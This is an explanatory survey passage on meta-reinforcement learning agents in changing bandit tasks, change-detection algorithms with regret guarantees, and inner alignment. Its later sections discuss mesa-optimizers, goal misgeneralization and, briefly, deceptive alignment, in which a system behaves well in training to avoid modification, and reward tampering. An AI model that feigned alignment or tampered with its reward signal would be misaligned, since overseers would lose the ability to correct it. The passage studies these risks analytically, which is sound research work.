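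AdA's tasks vary widely, but none of them changes while the agent is working on it. The world returns to its starting state after each attempt, the goal and rules stay the same, and the agent's memory is erased before the next task. Training therefore rewards AdA for finding hidden rules quickly but gives it no practice at abandoning a rule that has stopped working. Altering a rule between attempts in some training episodes would provide that practice.

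An agent trained on a wide distribution may also do poorly on rare tasks, because training maximizes average reward and rare tasks contribute little to the average. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) replaces the average over all tasks with conditional value at risk, the average over the fraction α of tasks with the lowest reward. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it close to 0 leaves only the worst task.

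The average rewards calculated earlier for the reversal task show how this could change what an agent learns. Suppose swaps are frequent (h = 0.05) in 10% of episodes and rare (h = 0.001) in the rest, and the agent can't tell which kind of episode it is in.

| Hazard rate the agent assumes | Average over all episodes | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.754 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.777 | 0.66 |

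Ordinary training would favour the agent that expects rare swaps, and training on the worst 10% would favour the one that expects frequent swaps.

The simplest way to train for the worst cases is to run a batch of tasks and learn only from those with the lowest rewards. When actor-critic methods do this in ordinary reinforcement learning, the usual value predictions bias the updates, because changing the policy also changes how likely the worst runs are. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias disappears in meta-RL, where the worst cases are whole tasks and the agent's policy doesn't affect how often the program draws each one.

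Learning from only a small part of each batch still wastes data, so Greenberg and colleagues developed RoML, which learns to identify low-reward tasks and draws them more often. In their continuous-control experiments, the simple method failed to learn at all, while RoML improved rewards on the worst tasks and sometimes also raised the overall average.

Low reward doesn't always mean that an agent has adapted badly, though. If the arms swap with probability 0.4 on every trial, even an ideal agent earns little more than chance. Training on the worst cases could consist mostly of episodes like this, where there is almost nothing to learn. Selecting tasks by regret, as AdA's archive does, should avoid them, because regret is low when no strategy would have done much better. With either method, the designers choose the range of tasks, and selection only changes which tasks within that range get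 more training.

### Transformers that reread their own history

A recurrent network updates its activity as each outcome arrives, and can later use only what that activity retains. A transformer can instead use the record of past observations, actions and rewards in its context each time it acts. Adapting this way with fixed weights, as AdA and the transformer version of RL² do, is called in-context reinforcement learning. Researchers can also train such a model without having it act. In algorithm distillation, the model learns to continue records of another algorithm's learning, and so reproduces that algorithm's improvement within its own context.

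Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey what happens to these models when the environment changes. If the task stays constant, a longer context provides more evidence. After a change, part of the context describes conditions that no longer hold, though it can become useful again if those conditions return.

A transformer has an advantage in that last case, because the old outcomes may still be in its context, whereas a recurrent network may have overwritten them. But a transformer doesn't automatically give old outcomes less weight. For example, a model might estimate an arm's payoff by averaging the last 100 pulls, which fill its context. If the reward probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the expected average takes 50 pulls to reach 0.5. After 100 pulls, the outcomes from before the drop have left the context, even if they are about to become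 relevant again.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* proved that a transformer can approximate the Bayesian average over all possible change points instead of using a plain average. The Bayesian average is essentially the segment-length calculation in SeCBAD. However, training may not produce this solution.

Some agents also retrieve experience from a store outside the context. Run and Ding point out that records can be out of date even if they resemble the present situation or show high rewards. After a reversal, a search for the most rewarding past actions would return many examples of choosing what is now the worse arm.

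They argue that the usual tests can't detect these failures. Researchers often report an agent's average reward on new tasks, or how much it improves as its context grows. Suppose two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and swap once in 1,000 trials. An agent that takes four trials to switch arms averages 0.897 per trial, and one that takes 40 averages 0.868. Both are close to the ideal of 0.9, although one adapts ten times as fast. An agent could also get a respectable average without adapting, by using a single cautious strategy that works tolerably under all conditions.

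Run and Ding recommend reporting how performance develops across changes, how long recovery takes, and how much reward the agent loses relative to the best action at each moment. They also recommend measuring how sensitive the agent is to stale context. This could be tested by deleting everything before the change from its context and checking whether its choices improve. If they do, the agent had been relying on outdated evidence.

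A language model can take the same kind of test if its prompt lists its past choices and their results. Run and Ding treat language-model agents as a bridge to their main subject. They include these agents only when feedback on an agent's actions affects its later decisions, which excludes models that merely remember a conversation.

The reversal task would suit a language model well because the whole history fits into a short text, but the results would be harder to interpret than those from a meta-RL agent. Researchers choose the hazard rates used to train a meta-RL agent, so they can calculate the ideal response. A language model learns mostly from text, with no known hazard rate, so researchers would have to infer one from its choices. With reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a model that switched arms after two losses following a long run of rewards would be acting as if the hazard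 rate were about 0.05, and one that switched after five losses as if it were about 0.001. The reward probabilities would have to swap at random times, or the model might follow a schedule.

### A change test with a guarantee

A trained network comes with no proof of how much reward it will lose when payoffs change, but theorists can provide one for some bandit algorithms. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAL, a method that adds an explicit change test to a bandit algorithm designed for constant payoffs.

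1. DAL plays each arm in a chosen set once and records the outcomes. These plays are called forced exploration.
2. After each of these plays, it tests whether the average payoff in that arm's record has changed.
3. If the test finds no change, the ordinary algorithm takes over for a fixed number of trials, and then DAL returns to the first step.
4. If the test does find a change, DAL erases all the records and restarts the ordinary algorithm from nothing.

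One version of the test considers every way to split an arm's n outcomes into an earlier and a later part. For a split after the first k outcomes, it calculates

GLR(k) = k · kl(m₁, m) + (n − k) · kl(m₂, m),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average payoffs before and after the split and m is the average of all n outcomes. For rewards of 1 or 0, kl(x, y) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between arms that pay with probabilities x and y. If the result exceeds a threshold for any split, the test declares a change.

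Suppose an arm gave 18 rewards in its first 20 outcomes and one in its next ten. The formula gives about 10 for a split after the 20th outcome, which means that the best-fitting pair of probabilities makes the data e¹⁰, or roughly 20,000, times as likely as the best-fitting single probability does. Because the test tries every split, one may score high by chance, and the threshold has to allow for this.

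Forced exploration lets the algorithm detect improvements in arms it would otherwise not try. If it keeps choosing an arm that yields 0.6 while another rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the first arm's outcomes don't reveal the change.

The test can be slow. If forced exploration takes up a tenth of all trials and there are two arms, each arm's record gains one outcome every 20 trials, so collecting ten outcomes after a change takes 200 trials. In the reversal task, an exact learner changes arms after about eight trials, even if it assumes only one swap in 1,000 trials. Unlike DAL, it is given the two reward probabilities and the rule that the arms swap. DAL also has to learn both arms again after a restart.

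In return, DAL has a proven limit on its regret. Roughly, its regret grows at the same rate as if someone had restarted the ordinary algorithm at each true change. A related paper gives an explicit formula for tasks with several states. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, show that with S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N changes, regret grows no faster than

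√(S · A · H³ · N · T),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

If the number of changes N stays fixed while the number of episodes T quadruples, the limit on total regret doubles, so the limit on average regret per episode halves. But if changes keep arriving at a constant rate h, then N = hT and the limit on total regret becomes proportional to T√h. Average regret then need not shrink at all, because the agent has to keep relearning its environment.

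The guarantees rest on several assumptions about the changes:

- Payoffs stay constant between abrupt changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues also identify conditions under which DAL copes with drift, but the main guarantee doesn't cover it.
- Each change noticeably alters the average payoff of at least one arm that the method monitors. The number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the change, so detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 16 times as many as detecting a shift of 0.8.
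- Changes are far enough apart for the test to collect outcomes before and after each one.
- The noise in the rewards has a known limit.
- In tasks with several states, the agent can reach the states where changes occur often enough to detect them.

DAL doesn't require the user to know how many changes there will be, when they will come or how large they will be. A meta-RL agent learns in training what changes to expect, so it reacts quickly when those expectations are right. DAL has no such expectations and needs more evidence before it reacts.

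A published guarantee can also be wrong. MASTER, an earlier method with a similar aim, detects changes by checking whether an algorithm's regret has exceeded its theoretical limit. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues identify an error in MASTER's proof that they believe can't be repaired. They also calculate that MASTER's test would have needed at least about 10¹⁹ episodes to detect a change in their simplest experiments. They report that their own methods outperformed existing ones in simulations, which is some evidence that their tests can detect changes in a practical amount of time.

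The change test could be combined with a meta-RL agent, since DAL accepts any algorithm for constant payoffs, including a network trained on constant bandits. When the test declares a change, clearing the network's hidden state would return it to the start of an episode. It was already trained to learn from that point, so it would need no further training. The combination might still have been too slow for Findling and Wyart's reversal games, which left only 25 trials after the swap. DAL's guarantee also wouldn't carry over, because the proof requires a known limit on the original algorithm's regret, which a trained network lacks.

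## Whether a learned learning procedure has goals of its own

Meta-RL agents entered the debate about AI safety because their training produces a second learning process that no one wrote. The outer loop selects weights that earn reward on the training tasks. The learned process, or inner loop, then determines what the agent does, and it might work toward something that merely accompanied reward during training instead of the objective that training rewarded. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment.

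### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search is its mesa-objective.

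Programmers choose the reward but not the mesa-objective. Training adjusts a network based on its behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour on every training task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and the difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

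The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so good results are not enough to satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the search for a good design. Similarly, an agent could collect a lot of reward without doing any search itself.

Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. In 2019, they wrote that RL² and Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research at the time. They did not inspect either network to see whether it performed a search.

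They also explain why varied tasks might favour search. Suppose training has a total optimization power P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. There are N kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy. The network can do x bits of optimization itself when it meets a task, but training must spend f(x) bits to find a network that can do this. The rest of P goes into tuning policies directly, divided among the N kinds of task. The best x maximizes

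(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, if f(x) = x², the best value is x = N/2, as long as P is large enough to cover f(x). More varied tasks therefore make it worth leaving more of the work to the network. But bandit tasks are far from meeting the assumption that each task needs a different policy. One short formula handles every episode of the reversal task, so a search would add little.

The most serious possibility in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a system whose objective differs from the training objective behaves well during training to avoid being modified. Such a system would have to understand that training can change it and expect the threat of modification to end. A basic bandit agent receives only its last action, its last reward and the trial number, so it has no way to learn about its training.

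### The 2020 exchange

Adam Scholl's *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms* (2020) summarized an interview with Botvinick and the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex for readers of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI safety. In his account, the DeepMind researchers were not trying to design a meta-learning algorithm and were surprised when one appeared. It seemed to require only a system with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce it.

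Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory. The agent can't see which arm is better, so a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far, which means it has to learn. Shah accepted that the learning takes place in the network's activity and that describing it as a separate learning algorithm is reasonable. He objected that readers were changing their minds because of a result they should have expected.

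Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimization and added that it was not evidence about the networks' internal structure either. The moderator who had featured the post withdrew most of the endorsement after reading Shah's comment.

The claim that a second learner appeared without anyone intending it is hard to defend. Hochreiter and colleagues trained networks to learn through changes in their recurrent activity in 2001, and Duan and colleagues set out to do the same with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also gave their network its past rewards as an input, and the network performed at chance without them. Shah's argument explains why a trained agent will use its history, but not what the agent will do when a pattern from training no longer holds.

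Another commenter pointed out that a very simple rule might be enough, such as usually picking the option that had given the most reward in the last ten steps. The essayist Gwern replied that meta-RL researchers believe their networks do more than this, and that the networks' activity approximates a Bayesian summary of the evidence. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison with exact solutions supports Gwern's view for bandits with fixed reward distributions. But an agent can keep an accurate summary and act on it through a simple rule, without searching.

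Scholl also asked why people don't regularly suffer catastrophic inner alignment failures if their brains work this way. A commenter answered that such failures might consist of people competently pursuing goals that their genes can't account for, and so need not look like dysfunction.

### Searching for a plan and controlling behaviour

In the discussion, Scholl suggested that the two-step task might show a search. The 2018 paper described its network as model-based, meaning that it used the probabilities linking actions to second states. It also explained model-based choice as looking ahead. However, an agent can do well on this task with a single number, its belief about which second state is currently rewarding. A reward in one state raises the belief in that state, whichever action led there. The agent then chooses the action that usually leads to the state it favours. It makes the choices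 expected of a planner without ever comparing possible plans.

The exact learner for the reversal task also acts on a single belief. It has no list of candidate plans, and no part of it represents the goal of earning reward. It is therefore not a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although it earns as much reward as any agent could from the same information.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the word "optimization" covers two things. A selection process searches through options for a good one, whereas a control process steers events as they happen, as a thermostat does. A controller need not represent its objective, so an observer may have to infer one from its behaviour. The reversal learner is a controller in this sense. Demski thinks both concepts are useful and objects to reserving the word "optimization" for selection. *Gradations of Inner Alignment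 Obstacles* goes further and argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require explicit search.

Whether an agent can plan affects what it could do with the wrong objective. A controller that has learned to head for red objects will use whatever skills its training gave it, while a planner with the same objective could work out new ways to reach them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if a planner's internal measure of reward is biased, improving its model of the world could make matters worse, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

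### Three things that can go out of date

An agent that does no searching or planning can still fail in a changed environment. Suppose that in the reversal task, with a hazard rate of 0.05, a light comes on above the better arm before every choice throughout training. The best policy is to choose the lit arm every time, which earns 0.8 per trial, so training does not push the agent to learn from its rewards.

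In the test, the light comes on above the worse arm instead. The agent keeps choosing the lit arm and earns 0.2 per trial. It could have earned about 0.70 by ignoring the light and tracking rewards.

A few errors in the light's signal during training would not prevent this. Suppose the light was right on 99% of training trials, with its errors scattered at random. Before each new trial, an ideal agent can be at most 95% sure of either arm, because there is always a 5% chance that the arms have just swapped. The odds for an arm based on past evidence are therefore at most 19 to 1, while the odds that the light is right are 99 to 1. The agent would follow the light on every trial, so losses would never change its choices, even though its hidden activity might register every loss.

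| What can go out of date | Where the agent keeps it | Can it change with frozen weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate of which arm pays | Hidden activity | Yes, after every outcome |
| The rule for revising the estimate, such as how many losses it takes to change arms | Weights | No |
| A learned attachment to a cue that used to predict reward, such as the light | Weights | No |

More varied training can replace the agent's attachment to the light with an estimate of whether the light is reliable. If the light had marked the worse arm throughout one training episode in ten, an exact learner would start each episode with odds of 9 to 1 that the light was reliable. Each loss on the lit arm divides these odds by four, so two losses at the start would bring them to about 0.6 to 1, and the agent would switch to the unlit arm. If the light had marked the worse arm in only one episode in 1,000,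 the agent would need five losses to switch. In both cases the agent can revise its reliance on the light, but how readily it does so is still fixed in the weights. If the light began marking the worse arm after 40 trials, the exact learner would take about 40 more to switch, because no training episode included such a change.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained agent that showed a similar attachment. The agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing but protected it from monsters. In its 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without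 monsters and did not have this problem.

Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but its behaviour fits a goal other than the intended one. Their definition does not require the system to search or even to represent a goal internally. Goal misgeneralization can also occur when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earned reward only for collecting a coin, which during training was always at the end of a game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

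### Following a partner into penalties

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), describes a case closer to the bandit agents. The team trained an LSTM agent in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it had to visit coloured spheres in a cycle whose order changed from episode to episode. The agent gained 1 point of reward for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. A partner that knew the order was present for part of the time, so the agent could follow the partner, remember the route and continue alone. The team trained the agent to earn reward and, as an additional objective, to predict the partner's position.

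Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway, accumulating penalties, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

The agent received the information it needed. Its inputs included its own past reward, which the DeepMind team modelled on RL² and on Wang and colleagues' agent. The penalties were also easy to use in principle. After a wrong sphere, a player can continue from there in either direction around the correct cycle, so with five spheres, two of the other four would give a reward. Even standing still would have avoided further penalties.

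The original experiments had shown the same weakness. In one episode, the partner took a correct route for 900 steps and then a wrong one, and the agent kept following the partner. In another, the partner took a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route by itself. The agent's hidden activity could store a new route, but the learned procedure copied the route from the partner and did not discard it despite the penalties.

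The team attributes this to training with nearly perfect partners. Following one almost always earned reward, so the agent had little practice at using penalties to judge a partner. The way the tasks grew harder may also have contributed. An agent trained only in a small, flat world with four spheres learned to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and eventually to find the order by experiment. The more capable agent, trained in worlds that grew larger as it improved, did not reach that last stage. The same kind of network can therefore learn to use reward to find the order, but whether it does so may depend on how the tasks grow harder during training.

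The agent's limited abilities make it harder to describe this failure as one of goals. Shah and colleagues' definition applies only if a system has the abilities needed for the intended goal, or could acquire them with a little tuning. The DeepMind team reports that its agent could not solve the task without a partner, so it may have kept following partly because it had not learned how to explore. But that doesn't explain why it failed to stop. Its skilful pursuit of the partner is also quite different from a breakdown, such as when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck.

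The agent may have learned the goal of following its partner, or it may have been seeking reward while treating the partner as infallible. Its behaviour fits both explanations, but its value output, which predicts future reward, could help to distinguish them. If the prediction stayed high as penalties accumulated, the agent had failed to learn that this partner was unreliable. If the prediction fell and the agent still followed, that would look more like a goal of following the partner that no longer depended on expected reward.

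Both teams suggest training with a wider range of partners, including bad ones. Like the episodes with an unreliable light, this would give the agent a reason to judge each partner by its results. Shah and colleagues found that a modest amount of variety was enough in the coin game, where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But designers have to know which features to vary, and many features of a training environment never change.

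### Changing the reward input

Shah and colleagues changed the partner and left the reward input correct. Another test would change the reward input after training. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion observed that a policy receives its previous reward like any other observation. During training this input always matches the reward that the outer loop counts, so training can't show which of the two the agent is pursuing.

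If a researcher reported every reward as a loss and every loss as a reward, an exact learner without a light would come to prefer the worse arm. It would follow the false reports as successfully as it normally follows true ones, so its actual reward would fall from 0.70 per trial to 0.30. If the researcher reported every outcome as a loss, the learner would change arms on every trial.

The results would be quite different for an agent that relied on a light.

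| What the agent learned to use | Reward per trial when the light marks the worse arm | Reward per trial when reward reports are inverted |
|---|---|---|
| The light | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The reward input | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An agent that kept earning 0.80 after the inversion would be ignoring its reward input and following a light that happened to be correct, so its score would not show that it cares about actual payoffs. A useful test therefore has to vary the cues and the reward input separately.

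In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's dopamine simulation, altering the prediction-error input shifted the network's choices. This shows that such a signal can steer the inner loop, but not that the signal is the agent's goal. An agent that wanted actual payoffs and trusted the signal would behave the same way, because in a bandit the signal is its only source of information about payoffs.

An agent that pursues the reported reward could behave differently from one that pursues the actual reward in an environment where agents can check their rewards independently or interfere with how they are reported. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes such interference, called reward tampering, as a possible form of goal misgeneralization. An ordinary bandit task doesn't allow tampering, so even an agent that had learned to pursue the reported number could increase it only by choosing arms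 that gave rewards.
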